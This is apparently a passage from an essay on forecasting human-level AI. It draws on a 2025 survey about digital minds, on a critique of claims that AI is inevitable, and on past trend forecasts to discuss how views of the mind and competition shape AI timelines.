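*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. It asked separately whether digital minds are possible and when they will be created, but it defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, which is different from intelligence. It also told participants to consider only digital minds with roughly a human's capacity for welfare or more.

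The median participant put the probability that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 percent, that anyone will ever create one at 73 percent, and that this will happen by 2100 at 65 percent. The median for 2050 was 50 percent. If these medians belonged to one person, the 35 percent chance of no digital mind by 2100 would break down like this:

- 10 points: digital minds are impossible
- 17 points: they are possible, but nobody ever creates one
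- 8 points: someone creates one after 2100

So even on consciousness, where doubts about computers are strongest, the possibility that computers can never be conscious accounts for less than a third of the chance that no conscious computer will exist this century. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, which would make the 90 percent figure too high for experts in general.

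A forecaster can't use that 90 percent as c, because it concerns consciousness rather than ability. For most people c should be higher, since people who believe a computer could feel as much as a person rarely deny that it could also do a person's job. Consistent with this, 89 percent of participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI. Caviola and Saad add that this may reflect confidence that AGI is near more than any firm view about which will come first.

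We also can't tell from these medians whether people with different views of the mind give different timelines. A survey would have to ask the same people whether a digital computer can do everything a brain does, how lucky evolution was, and when they expect human-level AI, then compare the answers person by person. It would help to ask for the date twice, once on the assumption that digital machines suffice and once without it. If people who doubt that assumption gave later dates even when told to accept it, then either their view of the mind would be affecting F(T) as well as c, or they would be pessimists about technology.

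### The argument against inevitability

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that these disagreements are less about technology than about history and philosophy. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who don't. Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics offer rival long-range forecasts, and strong skeptics think such forecasts aren't worth making.

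Bostrom is their example of a weak transformationalist. He wrote in 2009 that a radical transformation of humanity depends on technological trends continuing and superintelligence being feasible, and that neither is guaranteed. This is close to the formula above, with feasibility in place of c. A strong transformationalist sets c at 1 and assumes that F(T) will also reach 1.

Past forecasts give some reason to distrust that confidence. In 1904 the American historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal output as evidence for a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics have made similar mistakes. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who argues that growth always levels off in an S-shaped curve, fitted such a curve to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72 percent. In the United States it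 is now around 92 percent. A forecaster who assumes that a trend will level off needs evidence for where.

Fisher and Severini say that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon has to defend three claims: that non-biological intelligence is possible and we could recognise it, that the historical process stays much the same over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who thought the claims were independent and gave each a 90 percent chance would be only 73 percent confident of all three. This is a good argument against certainty, but the claim about exponential improvement is stronger than necessary, because steady progress would also reach human-level AI eventually, only later. Stagnation, their term for new obstacles multiplying faster than anyone can overcome them, could prevent that. F(T) might then level off well below 100 percent even though digital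 machines suffice for human-level AI.

They also claim that science cannot prove an answer to any of these questions, partly because what counts as intelligence depends on the observer's beliefs. That may be true of understanding or consciousness, but it is much less true of human-level AI as a forecaster defines it, because testers can check whether a system does a particular job.

Fisher and Severini's most useful point for forecasters is that belief in inevitability can bring AI forward. They conclude that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge observed in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to superintelligence because they stood to gain so much. Competition of this kind can raise F(T), but it can't raise c, because no amount of spending will make a digital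 computer do what digital computers can't. Decisions can also lower F(T). Zvi thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully automates its own improvement less than a year away, but he also writes that the companies could choose to stop.
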